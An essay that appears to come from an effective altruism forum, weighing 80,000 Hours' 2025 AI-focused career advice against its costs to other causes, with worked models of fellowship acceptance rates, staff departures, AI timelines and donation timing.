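The time an application takes depends on how far the applicant gets. The applicant who recorded SPAR's acceptance rate also spent about 22 hours applying unsuccessfully to MATS. Four of those hours went on the general application, 13 on applications to particular research groups and five on tests. In MATS's summer 2026 round, about one in six of the 804 people who reached the final stage received an offer, so people with a reasonable chance of an offer did most of the work.

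The total time spent applying is still large. If all 2,203 applicants spent four hours on the first form and the 804 finalists spent another 13 each, that is about 19,000 hours, or roughly 150 hours for every offer. These timings come from one person in an earlier round, so the true figure could be very different.

An application is also a less informative test of suitability than it seems. Suppose 15 per cent of MATS's applicants would make good researchers, and the selectors make no mistakes, so all 126 offers go to people in that group. About 10 per cent of the rejected applicants would still make good researchers. A rejection then lowers an applicant's chance of being suitable only from 15 per cent to about 10, which is a weak reason to change careers.

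Selectors do make mistakes. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who eventually did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If an expert who knows the candidates can misjudge them like this, a student is unlikely to learn much from a form rejection letter.

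Applying for a job in AI safety takes little time or money, but preparing to apply may take much more. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models someone who leaves a stable job for an unpaid sabbatical to try to enter the field. Suppose the year costs her $80,000 in lost pay and she has a one-in-ten chance of success. To break even, the new job would have to be worth at least $800,000 more to her than the old one, counting both her income and the value she puts on the good she would do. Someone who thinks she can prevent a catastrophe may accept that bet, but she should recognize it as a bet. If she can keep her job and apply in the evenings, she needs far less confidence that she will succeed.

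### The reply that AI needs every kind of skill

Another reply is that people poorly suited to research may still be well suited to other work in AI safety. Employers told MATS in interviews that they wanted people who could manage projects, explain technical issues to officials and work effectively with government, as well as people who could run experiments. They also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took over more of it. A former civil servant might therefore be more useful than another programmer.

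But these people may find it harder to get into the field. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that nearly all entry programmes are for researchers, although most people in the field agree that research is not its most neglected career. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 6.4 per cent of applicants for hands-on technical research and 3.8 per cent of applicants for policy and strategy. Some people applied for both.

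Experienced professionals also complain that employers don't know how to interpret their CVs. Five of the seven hiring-side interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes applicants had attended. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI work, but in the commenter's experience, public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information.

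So the advice that work on AI risk needs many skills may be correct about what would reduce the risk but a poor guide to who will get a job this year. It would raise the fit of the graduate in the worked example, but not necessarily her chance of being useful to an employer who is hiring.

### Can a caveat offset a ranking?

In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours said in one sentence that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involve helping AGI go well, but that not everyone should work on AI. The caveat is prominent enough that an attentive reader will see it. Readers learn where to look for impactful work, but they have to work out for themselves whether they are an exception, and what to do if they are.

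Readers also have much better information about causes than about themselves. They can find estimates of how many times more important one problem is than another, but nobody can tell a 20-year-old whether her fit for AI research is 0.2 or 1.0. The organisation itself says that differences in fit can be large enough to reverse a ranking. But people will tend to rely on the published estimates of importance, because they can only guess at their own fit.

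A caveat may also put off people who would be good at the work. Suppose 100 readers are considering AI and 20 of them are well suited to it. If the caveat discourages 30 per cent of both the suitable and the unsuitable readers, 14 suitable people remain out of 70. That is still one in five, so the group is smaller but no better suited to the work. If imposter syndrome is as common as Greenberg's survey suggests, the caveat could discourage suitable readers more often than the others and make the group worse.

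More specific advice would help. Advisers could list the acceptance rate for each fellowship they recommend, the hours an application usually takes, and the previous experience of people who got in. They could also begin by asking what a reader is good at, then suggest the best opportunities for that person across several causes. One of the 2020 contributors similarly told people to spend more time on the particular openings available to them and less on abstract categories.

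Employers could help by suggesting alternatives when they reject applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other programmes and ways to improve their skills. A letter could also mention biosecurity or animal welfare jobs that would use the applicant's existing skills. For someone who has just spent 22 hours on an application, that might be more persuasive than a general statement that AI isn't for everyone.

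University organisers have a harder task, because the students they advise often haven't chosen a cause. After the 2025 announcement, an organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice. The group had presented it as offering advice on every kind of effective altruist career, and was already uneasy about how much it leaned towards AI. Staff suggested offering students several advisers and adding caveats about what 80,000 Hours might overlook. Another forum user preferred the new openness to an appearance of neutrality, since students could now see where the advice was likely to lead.

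80,000 Hours could test whether its caveat works. It could show half its new readers the ranking of problems first, and the other half questions about their skills and temperament first. A year later, it could ask both groups where they had applied, what had happened and whether they were glad they had tried. If the two groups made similar choices, critics would have less reason to blame the ranking.

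## Whether other causes are losing people

A campaigner who leaves a hen welfare charity for a job in AI safety may do more good there, but the charity loses her work. 80,000 Hours accepted in 2025 that its new strategy would leave other causes more neglected. It didn't estimate by how much, and the evidence for such an estimate is patchy.

### Leavers, diverted newcomers and people who never join

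A cause can lose staff who resign to work on AI. It can also lose newcomers, such as a student who would have gone into animal advocacy but reads about AI first and chooses it instead. And it can lose people who never join the movement because the first thing they find is a website about AI, which doesn't interest them.

AI can shrink another cause's workforce by drawing away staff or potential recruits, but only the resignations are easy to see. Suppose that a tenth of the 500 workers in the earlier example leave each year and 50 recruits replace them. If AI draws away another 2 per cent of the staff each year, about 461 people remain after five years. If recruitment falls by a fifth instead, about 459 remain. If both happen, 421 remain, and under the logarithmic formula the next recruit would do about 19 per cent more good than before.

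When someone never joins effective altruism, every cause, including AI safety, loses a potential supporter. For example, AI safety would have lost Romain's donations if he had skipped the site he found while looking for general advice.

### What a departure costs

A charity doesn't lose everything a leaver would have done, because somebody usually takes over. If the leaver does L units of good a year and would have stayed for T years, the replacement does R units a year, and the post stays empty for V years, then

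cost of the departure = (L − R) × T + R × V

Suppose two people each produce 10 units of work a year and leave jobs they would otherwise have kept for four more years. One is a programme officer, whose post stays empty for three months and then goes to a strong runner-up who produces 9 units a year. Over the four years, 6.25 of the 40 units she would have produced are lost. The other is a founder. The board takes a year to find a successor, who produces only 4 units a year, so 28 units are lost.

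When someone leaves a charity, the whole field can lose more than that charity does, because the replacement often comes from a similar charity. Suppose a director who did 100 units of work a year leaves, and a deputy from a second charity takes over and does 80. An officer from a third charity takes the deputy's old job and does 40 units, where the deputy did 50. An outsider then takes the officer's old job and does 18, where the officer did 20. The field loses 32 units a year in total, 20 of them at the first charity.

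The founder's new employer may also have had another good applicant. If that applicant would have done the AI job nine-tenths as well, the founder adds only 4 units of AI work in four years. Each of those units would have to be worth seven units of her old work to make up for the 28 she left behind. The required value is lower if the rejected applicant does something useful elsewhere.

Rethink Priorities' survey of 25 leaders at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum gives a rough idea of what these gaps are worth. Suppose a junior post has a 90 per cent chance of attracting a good runner-up and a senior post only 50 per cent, and that a post with no good runner-up stays empty. On the averages reported earlier, the expected cost of losing the first-choice candidate is about $107,000 for the junior post and $953,000 for the senior one.

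An organization may not hire its second-choice candidate, even if that person wants the job. The median respondent valued a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring someone.

Those questions were about hiring, but an experienced employee who leaves takes knowledge that no applicant has. In earlier surveys, leaders put the cost of losing a current employee for three years at more than $1 million for junior staff and $7 million for senior staff. But those estimates were for an employee who would work for nobody else in the meantime, and they didn't account for a replacement. The cost of a real departure probably lies between the two sets of figures.

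The leaders put a much higher value on someone joining the community. They valued a person with the lifetime potential of a typical junior hire at about $2 million, and one with the potential of a senior hire at about $7.3 million. Rethink Priorities calculated that a project with a 10 per cent chance of bringing in one such junior recruit each year might justify a budget of $200,000. If these figures are even roughly right, an adviser should worry more about people who never join than about the occasional resignation.

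Relying on the dollar amounts would be unwise because participants had half an hour for the whole survey, and a shorter version sent to other organisations drew only seven replies.

### Where effective altruists worked, and how they changed their minds

The clearest breakdown of where effective altruists work is from 2019. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) combined answers from the 2019 EA Survey with grant records, and called the results extremely rough. The last column of the table shows how the leaders at the 2024 forum thought money should be split over the following five years.

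| Cause | Share of the most engaged members working on it, 2019 | Share of the movement's money, 2019 | Share of money leaders wanted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 18% | 10% | 26.8% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 13% | 14.7% |
| Global health | 6% | 44% | 15.7% |
| Biosecurity | 4% | 10% | 8.2% |

Most of the remaining members worked on building the movement, improving reasoning or comparing causes. Six years before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy, three times as many of the most engaged members worked on AI as on global health.

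In its 2019 survey, Rethink Charity also asked people whether they had changed cause since joining. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42 per cent had. Among those who had changed, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty (roughly a quarter of everyone who answered), and 54 per cent had moved towards protecting the long-term future, a category that included AI.

These figures are old, and they show which cause people thought most important, not where they worked. Someone can think AI matters most and still work at a malaria charity. The survey also missed anyone who had left the movement because of its priorities.

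When Rethink Charity made people choose a single broad cause, 84 per cent of those who chose global poverty had never changed their minds, while 55 per cent of those who chose the long-term future had. Global poverty kept some of its original supporters but won few converts, so it depended on newcomers who already cared about it. Longtermist causes depended heavily on people who had first come for something else. If that is still true, and the 2025 strategy puts off newcomers interested in poverty, it will hurt global health first and may later deprive AI safety of converts.

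### Global health

The evidence that people are leaving global health jobs for AI is anecdotal. Niel Bowerman, who runs 80,000 Hours, came to effective altruism through global health. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Matt Reardon described a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. He was reporting an impression, and he didn't say how many had ever worked on anything else.

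Defenders can fairly reply that global health hardly depends on the movement for staff. By the 2019 estimate, about 133 of its most engaged members worked on global poverty. That is far fewer people than the World Health Organization alone employs, and most vaccination campaigns would have carried on as before if all 133 had left. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* notes that global health and animal welfare had their own movements before effective altruists joined them, whereas AI safety largely developed within effective altruism.

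The reply applies less well to the few people who start new charities or decide which existing ones deserve more money. An evaluator who moves millions of dollars to a better programme can matter far more than one additional worker, and few people at large health agencies do that work.

It also leaves out donors. Global health received 44 per cent of the movement's money in 2019. If 500 people who would each have given $2,000 a year to malaria charities never hear about effective giving because the site they visit is mostly about AI, those charities would lose $1 million a year without knowing it. At the earlier figure of $100 per year of healthy life, that is enough for about 10,000 years.

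Career advisers were steering people away from global health well before 2025. 80,000 Hours estimated that global health received 30 per cent of the movement's combined money and labour in 2019, while leaders surveyed in 2020 thought 9 per cent would be ideal. 80,000 Hours therefore suggested that anyone torn between global health and a cause with too few resources should "default away from global health". But nearly all of the excess was money. Very few of the movement's people worked on global health, and following the advice would have left it with fewer.

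### Animal welfare

There is more evidence on hiring in animal advocacy, but it doesn't clearly link staff shortages to AI. In 2021, *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys* found that charities' biggest problem was a lack of money, closely followed by a lack of qualified applicants. Leadership, fundraising and policy jobs were the hardest to fill. Participants in the *2024 Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum* still reported shortages of fundraisers, managers, negotiators and campaign leaders.

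Charities had these problems before March 2025, so the new strategy can't have caused them. It could make them worse, though, because AI safety organisations want many of the same people. Leaders at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skill to recruit for across the movement, at an average of 6.8 out of 7, while philosophical training scored 3.0. An animal charity would probably lose more from a fundraising director going into AI than from a philosophy graduate doing so.

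People who advise job-seekers in animal advocacy describe candidates for junior posts being rejected in one competitive hiring round after another. A charity with dozens of good applicants for an entry-level job loses little when one of them chooses to work on AI risk instead.

Faunalytics' *Why Did You Quit?* asked 16 former executive directors of animal advocacy organisations why they left. Ten said they were burnt out or too tired to continue, seven felt they weren't making enough of a difference, and six felt their board didn't support them. Five thought they could have a bigger impact in another role. Some of those five may have had AI in mind, but Faunalytics doesn't mention it.

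Conditions inside the organisations look like a larger problem. Half of the directors who hadn't founded their organisation reported harassment or discrimination by someone involved in it, while none of the founders did. Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. Still, a funder who wants to keep leaders in animal advocacy might do better to pay for competent boards and higher salaries than to object to career advice.

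AI could also shrink the field even if nobody leaves it for AI work. In *AI talent and the future of animal advocacy*, Sofia Balderson, who leads a community for people trying to end factory farming, considers what could happen if small teams use AI tools for work they once gave to junior staff. She doesn't predict this, but says charities might hire fewer beginners and later have fewer experienced people to promote. The remaining senior staff would then take on more work and be harder to replace, so each departure would do more harm.

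Critics may blame 80,000 Hours if animal charities hire fewer graduates over the next few years. Its career advice would be a plausible cause if charities advertised as many junior posts as before but got fewer good applicants. AI tools or a lack of money would be more likely if charities advertised fewer junior posts and still got plenty of applicants.

Interest in animal welfare was growing before the strategy changed. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, report that it was among the top-rated causes for the first time, and that only its rating and AI's had risen since 2022. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for eight years by then, so its ranking alone hadn't stopped members from caring more about animals. The survey can't show whether they were also taking jobs in the field.

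### Biosecurity

Critics used to point most often to the gap between the 18 per cent of highly engaged members working on AI in 2019 and the 4 per cent working on biosecurity. 80,000 Hours estimated these groups at about 430 and 96 people, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

Whether the gap was too wide depends on how much more important AI is. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. If both risks are equally easy to reduce, there should be three people on AI for every one on biosecurity under the logarithmic formula. With 526 people in total, that would have meant moving about 35 from AI to biosecurity. In 2024, leaders also wanted money split a little over 3 to 1, though some of them may have had Ord's figures in mind.

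A few departures matter a lot in such a small field. If ten of the 96 had moved to AI, biosecurity would have lost a tenth of its workforce and AI would have grown by about 2 per cent. Even if AI is three times as important, the loss would be about 60 per cent larger than the gain under the formula.

The ratio may be very different today. The 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety, but a new comparison would need an equally recent count for biosecurity. The old ratio also doesn't show that anyone left biosecurity for AI. Forum users have suggested that better pay and higher status attract people to AI, but biosecurity has its own difficulty recruiting, because describing a worst-case attack in detail might help somebody carry one out.

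Members' ratings of biosecurity fell between 2022 and 2024, although it stayed among the highest-rated causes. Pedersen and Moss think the COVID-19 pandemic probably helped raise ratings in 2020, so the later fall may only reflect fading memories of the pandemic.

Biosecurity is better protected under the new strategy than global health or animal welfare, because much of it remains in scope. 80,000 Hours has also updated its material on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. People whose interest in pandemics has nothing to do with AI are the most likely to miss out, and 80,000 Hours suggested that someone start a separate careers organisation for them.

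### Newcomers and university groups

One commenter pointed out in 2025 that people already doing well in another cause were never the main audience for 80,000 Hours. The new strategy is more likely to affect people who haven't yet chosen a cause.

In 2024, about 12 of the 38 episodes on the podcast's main feed focused on AI. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, told forum users in 2025 that the team tentatively expected about 80 per cent to do so over the next two years. At 38 episodes a year, the number on other subjects would fall from 26 to around eight. The team has since hired more staff, including two new hosts, but with 80 per cent of episodes on AI, it would have to release 130 a year to keep making 26 on other subjects.

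Rodriguez was replying to a listener who thought a single episode could change how much talent and money a neglected problem attracted. The listener gave the example of Meghan Barrett's interview about insects, and doubted that many of the people who acted on such episodes would otherwise have worked on AI. If the listener was right, dropping an episode about insects would lose insect welfare several supporters and give AI safety little except the freed staff time. Rodriguez accepted that the podcast would do less to motivate work on other problems, and said she was very sad about it. She still thought the team should spend most of its time on what it considered the most important issue of the decade.

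One University of Chicago organiser expected to stop referring newcomers to 80,000 Hours, and a former organiser there called the change a net loss for student groups. The former organiser said the chance of a personal advice call had been a good incentive for students to finish an introductory course, and the application exercises were useful even to those who never got a call. Groups would now need another source of advice for members who hadn't settled on a cause.

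Other organisers were less worried. One ran compulsory one-to-one career conversations using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours, and planned to keep assigning the 80,000 Hours career guide because it covers many approaches to doing good. A passer-by at that group's stall had already come across the guide in a university course with no connection to effective altruism. A major publisher released a new edition in 2026, which adds two chapters on AI but keeps the guide's general focus. These comments come from a handful of organisers and don't show how many groups stopped making referrals or what their students did next.

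The 2023 supplement to the *EA Survey* gives a rough idea of how many newcomers the movement might lose. In it, 57.2 per cent of members thought they probably would have joined even if the movement had neglected their favourite causes, while 31.5 per cent thought they probably wouldn't have.

Romain warned that the movement might lose 13.5 per cent of its new members and donors if it focused narrowly on AI. If 13.5 per cent is the share who arrive through 80,000 Hours, and 31.5 per cent of them would stay away, the movement would lose about 4 per cent of its recruits. The loss could be smaller, because some people come for AI in the first place and the movement still supports other causes, or larger, because the survey missed people who never joined.

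### New audiences and new money

80,000 Hours hopes the change will also bring in people its old message didn't reach. Staff mentioned older people, and people who respond more to urgency than to a general appeal to do good. They also thought AI seemed less abstract to the public than it once had.

The early signs are mixed. According to 80,000 Hours' update for late 2025, its video about a malfunctioning chatbot had passed three million views, far more than the number of people its advisers will ever speak to. Visits to its website had fallen over the year, which it attributed mainly to a cut in marketing. Neither figure shows how many people changed their careers. A yearly count, by cause, of the jobs people found through its job board would be more informative.

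The new approach could be better overall even if it reaches fewer people. Suppose the old one brought in 100 recruits, 30 for AI and 70 for other causes, and the new one brings in 90, 60 for AI and 30 for other causes. AI gains 30 people and the other causes lose 40. The change is worthwhile if an extra person in AI does more than a third more good than an extra person elsewhere. In the earlier worked example, an extra person in AI did two-thirds more good, so 80,000 Hours would be right to make the change. But AI's advantage would shrink as more people went into AI and fewer into the other causes.

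Some defenders expect the AI boom to help other causes by making people rich enough to fund them. This would be welcome in animal advocacy, where money was the main bottleneck in 2021, and a few large donors could replace the gifts of many people who never joined. But more money would also make experienced staff more valuable. Balderson warns that charities may struggle to use extra money if too few people are ready for responsible jobs. If a new donor offers $10 million a year for animal charities that cost $500,000 each to run, it could fund 20 of them. If only eight people are able and willing to lead one, $6 million will go unspent or to weaker projects, and the field will have one fewer charity for each potential director who has left for AI.

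## Whether transformative AI makes other work pointless

The loss of staff and donors from other causes matters much less if AI will soon make their work pointless, as some effective altruists believe. They argue that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, will solve the problems people in those causes work on, kill everyone, or change the world so much that people should wait and make new plans afterwards.

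Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined these three arguments in 2025. In the forum discussion that followed, Clatterbuck distinguished between AI undercutting a project and AI outweighing it. AI undercuts a malaria project if the project does less good because AI is coming, and outweighs it if the project does as much good as ever but work on AI does more. A critic replied that people mostly put AI first because they think it outweighs everything else, so the three arguments hardly matter.

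The critic is right about anyone who thinks AI work is hundreds of times more valuable than work on other causes. The arguments matter more if the causes are close in value. They also matter to people who will stay in global health or animal welfare and want to know which projects are still worth doing.

### If AI solves the other problems

Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, gives a simple version of the first argument. If people build a superintelligence that shares their values, it should be able to deal with disease, pandemics and factory farming. Albert therefore wants more time and money spent on making sure it shares those values.

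This follows only if aligned AI arrives soon and quickly solves these problems. One commenter argued that even if AGI arrives in five years and then ends every disease, many children will die of malaria before then, and donors can save some of them now.

Another commenter thought AI might simply make states and companies more powerful, in which case it would solve the problems they want solved. An AI that obeys the owner of a chicken farm, for example, might only make the farm cheaper to run.

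Optimists answer that AI could make animal-free meat so cheap and tasty that the farms would close anyway. One forum user thought this might take only a couple of years once AI had designed an efficient process, because investors could build many plants at once. Clatterbuck accepted that construction was probably not the main obstacle, and worried more that people might not want the product or that the law might block it.

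The Rethink Priorities researchers proposed a test for deciding which problems AI could solve without much human help. Some problems need only an invention, while others also need somebody to make it affordable, governments to allow it and the public to accept it. The test also includes whether opponents will gain from AI. Mosquitoes won't gain from it, but meat companies can use the same AI systems as animal charities and spend far more on them.

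The more steps a problem involves, the less likely AI is to manage all of them. The percentages here are invented.

| What has to happen | Malaria | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a technical solution | 95% | 90% |
| The solution becomes affordable | 80% | 80% |
| Governments allow or support it | 70% | 40% |
| People accept it | 90% | 40% |
| All four | 48% | 12% |

Multiplying the figures assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. If meat without animals became much cheaper than ordinary meat, shoppers and politicians might change their minds together. Raising both of the 40 per cent figures to 80 brings the result for factory farming to 46 per cent. Much of the disagreement about factory farming is therefore about how far low prices change people's views.

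The first argument also applies to much AI safety work. Albert, like Christiano, hopes that AI systems will solve alignment. If they do, someone training to be an alignment researcher has much the same problem as someone training to be a malaria researcher.

Defenders can reply that making AI safe has to come first, because AI can cure malaria once it is safe, but nobody can align a system that has already seized power. This argument supports work that has to be done early, but it gives weaker support to research that AI systems will soon do better and faster. Political work on AI does well on the Rethink Priorities test, because it depends on governments and the public, and because AI will also be helping companies that want to avoid regulation.

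### If AI kills everyone

People who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone dismiss other work for a different reason. They argue that little of what a health or animal charity achieves will last if everyone is dead in ten years, so the best way to help poor people or animals is to prevent that.

How much value this takes away depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose a donor saves a child who would otherwise live for another 60 years. Transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, which puts it about ten years away on average. If there is a one-in-ten chance that its arrival kills everyone, the child can expect

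0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 more years

If the chance is one in two, the child can expect 35 years. Even if it is nine in ten, the child can expect 15 years, so the donation keeps a quarter of its value.

These figures could be too low, because AI that goes well might give the child a much longer and healthier life. People who expect AI to end disease therefore have an extra reason to save children now, so that those children live to benefit.

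Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also make most other work irrelevant, yet few people conclude that everybody should work on preventing them. Defenders reply that AI is more likely both to cause a catastrophe and to leave no survivors. If true, that is a reason to think AI outweighs the other causes, but it doesn't show that they are pointless.

Many bad outcomes would also leave people and animals alive. If a dictatorship used AI to stay in power for centuries, or companies used it to expand factory farming, earlier work on democracy or attitudes to animals could matter more than it does today. If extinction were practically certain, AI safety work would be pointless too. The argument that transformative AI makes other work pointless therefore holds only if the danger is very likely but preventable.

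### A 10 per cent chance each year

A simple model covers all three arguments at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AI ends a programme's relevance, for whatever reason. The chance that the programme still matters after t years is then 0.9^t. If it does 100 units of good a year for 20 years, starting immediately, the expected total is

100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) = 100 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 878

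Without AI the total would be 2,000, so the programme keeps about 44 per cent of its value. A project with a single payoff after 20 years keeps 12 per cent, while help delivered this year keeps nearly all of its value.

A 10 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI compounds to 41 per cent over five years. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), who makes grants for alternatives to animal products, uses a range of 25 to 60 per cent for the five-year chance. The table shows how much value a programme keeps at each end of that range if it stops being relevant as soon as transformative AI arrives.

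| Chance within five years | Chance each year | Kept by steady benefits over 20 years | Kept by one payoff after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | 61% | 32% |
| 41% | 10% | 44% | 12% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 29% | 3% |

One forum user thought the Rethink Priorities researchers should have considered a milder claim, that AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 per cent of the value of other work. At a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the two examples lose 56 and 88 per cent of their value, so the milder claim is about right for programmes that take decades to pay off, but wrong for many of the things charities do.

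Malaria nets are the clearest exception, because their value depends little on AI developments in the 2040s. A net lasts about three years, and if it protects equally well each year, it keeps 90 per cent of its value.

Corporate campaigns for farmed animals lose more of their value. If a company takes two years to move its hens out of cages, and the change would then help hens for ten years, the campaign keeps 53 per cent of its value. That is a serious loss, but many campaigns would still be worth running, especially if they persuade companies to act quickly.

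Building a movement looks worst. If an organisation spends ten years recruiting and training people who then do 100 units of good a year for 20 years, its work keeps 15 per cent of its value. This assumes that none of the movement's influence survives the arrival of AI. If there were a one-in-five chance that it survived, and the movement then did five times as much good because people were deciding how to use AI, the movement would be worth as much as if AI had never come. Movement builders therefore have good reason to ask what their members could do during the transition.

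The model also assumes that a programme stops mattering on the day AI arrives. If a cure or a new kind of food takes another five years to reach people, the steady programme keeps 65 per cent of its value instead of 44 per cent.

The result strengthens the case for advising people to work on AI, but doesn't settle it. In the earlier worked example, the next worker did two-thirds more good in AI than in the other cause. If the other cause keeps 44 per cent of its value and AI work keeps all of it, the next worker does 3.8 times as much good in AI. The campaigner who was thirty times as productive in animal welfare should still stay there. AI work will also lose value for some people, such as a student who needs three years of training and has a 27 per cent chance of finishing after transformative AI has arrived.

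### Whether to wait

The third argument is that AI will change prices, politics and technology beyond recognition, whether it turns out well or badly. On this view, a plan made now will probably suit that world poorly, so people should gather resources and act once they know more.

The argument is easiest to apply to money. In a podcast summarised in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill suggests that large donors who take transformative AI seriously might plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it. They could then spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, buying AI labour instead of searching for staff. He thinks the case is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that the case could fail altogether if philanthropists can only learn to give well by trying one thing after another in the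 real world, because extra intelligence wouldn't speed that up.

A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, would give 30 to 50 per cent. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. In Carol N's example, $1 billion could be half of all the relevant giving this year. If all donors' wealth grew tenfold, the resulting $10 billion might be 1 per cent of a trillion dollars in annual giving. Carol N also points out that new organisations need time to work out what to do and earn people's trust.

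Someone who expects money to matter less after AI arrives will want to spend even sooner. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, models a donor who wants to give equal amounts each year until AI arrives but doesn't know when that will be. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, the donor spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15 per cent of the total in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five.

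Waiting makes less sense for a career, because nobody can invest this year's work and get ten years of work back later. A campaigner can use the time to train, but a charity that shuts down will lose its staff and much of what they know. Some of what charities learn now will also stay useful. For example, AI may change how farmers keep hens without changing which injuries cause hens pain.

Uncertainty about AI doesn't automatically make a programme less valuable. If AI is equally likely to double or halve a programme's value, a programme worth 100 today has an expected value of 125. To show that people should stop working on it, a critic has to explain why AI is more likely to lower the programme's value than raise it, or why the same work would do more good later.

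A strict version of this argument would probably also count against AI safety work, since expertise in today's systems may go out of date, as Ord warned. Yet few people conclude that safety researchers should wait.

### Replanning around AI

Conrad proposes that funders in other causes keep their goals but choose projects that would still be valuable if transformative AI arrived soon. Conrad compares this with the 2024 US election. Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, yet most funders in global health and climate had prepared little for what his government might do. They were badly exposed when it dismantled the aid agency USAID.

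Some projects are AI-contingent, meaning that their value depends heavily on when and how transformative AI arrives. For instance, if AI speeds up research on growing meat from cells, the main obstacle may become laws against selling it. Conrad would therefore put more money into policy work now. Conrad also thinks most causes have neglected projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as the usual grant if AI arrived soon. If there were a one-in-four chance of that, and the project did no good otherwise, it would still do 2.5 to 25 times as much good as the usual grant on average.

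Campaigners for farmed animals might need new demands. Farms are starting to use sensors and AI to monitor animals, so campaigners could ask companies to prove that their animals are healthier, as well as that they have removed the cages. But the same technology may make farms more profitable, and companies could use it to argue that cages no longer matter.

Education charities working on global poverty already have evidence on AI tutoring to consider in their plans. In Ghana, pupils who used an AI maths tutor over WhatsApp for eight months improved by 5.1 points on a 35-question test, while a comparison group improved by 2.1. A quarter of the pupils dropped out of the study because of irregular attendance, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, a charity planning a ten-year teacher training programme would be unwise to ignore results like these.

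The commenter Dicentra found it strange that someone could expect transformative AI so soon without even reconsidering their work in another cause. Conrad agreed that people should reconsider, and had been doing so for months. But Conrad expected few funders to switch causes, partly because they know their own fields best and partly because of personal identity. Conrad also admitted that replanning might still be a form of denial.

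Other forum users raised similar doubts about the Rethink Priorities analysis. One said it would be surprising if the most important causes were nearly the same whether or not transformative AI was close. The commenter feared that people would make small changes to what they were already doing without asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. This worry is fair, because a charity director who asks only how AI affects the charity will usually find some reason to carry on.

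### MacAskill's proposal

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wants the effective altruism movement to revise its plans and take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, which he thinks involves much more than technical safety. He rejects both letting the movement fade away now that AI safety has its own institutions and retreating to its original causes.

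His list of neglected topics includes the character and welfare of AI systems, the rights they should have, AI-enabled coups, AI that manipulates people's beliefs, and who should govern space. He keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and biosecurity on the list. His suggested shares are rough:

| Part of the movement | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Teaching material on causes beyond the four established ones | 30% or more |
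| Online debate about the transition to a world with AGI | About 50% |
| People working mainly on causes beyond the established ones | About 15% now, rising to 30% or more |
| People who might move into those causes within a few years | 50% or more |

MacAskill believes a person who enters one of the new fields will usually do more good than another technical safety researcher. AI safety has fellowships and well-paid jobs, while many of the other fields have almost no way to enter. He admits that having few organisations to join is also a drawback. He expects most people to follow other careers until the fields have grown.

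How convincing this argument is depends on how likely AI is to seize power. In the comments, MacAskill discussed an example in which the chance of takeover is 90 per cent, and humanity loses half of the future's potential value through other mistakes even if it avoids takeover. The expected value of the future is then 5 per cent of the best possible outcome. The table compares this with a 10 per cent chance of takeover.

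| What people achieve | Value if takeover risk starts at 90% | Value if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 45% |
| Halve the takeover risk | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Halve the other losses | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Halve both | 41% | 71% |

If the risk of AI takeover is 90 per cent, halving it adds nine times as much value as halving the other losses. If the risk is 10 per cent, halving the other losses adds nine times as much. People who are very worried about takeover can therefore reasonably stay with AI safety, unless the other problems are much easier to reduce. MacAskill thinks it is probably easier to halve both problems than to eliminate takeover risk, so he would work on both even if the takeover risk were high.

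Commenters also questioned whether people could make progress on the new topics. One thought that problems like AI welfare might take decades of philosophical work, and that a movement devoted to solving them quickly would become overconfident and make it harder to agree on a long pause in AI development. Another warned that newcomers could easily do harm in fields with few mentors and little feedback. An adviser should consider that risk before sending students into a subject that barely exists, although a few careful people could contribute a lot to it.

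### Whether this widens the advice or absorbs other causes

MacAskill's proposal would make advice about AI useful to more people, such as lawyers and philosophers, who might find suitable work under it more easily than in technical safety. It also gives people in the older causes an argument for staying involved, because a transition that left billions of people poor, or billions of animals in cages, would not have gone well.

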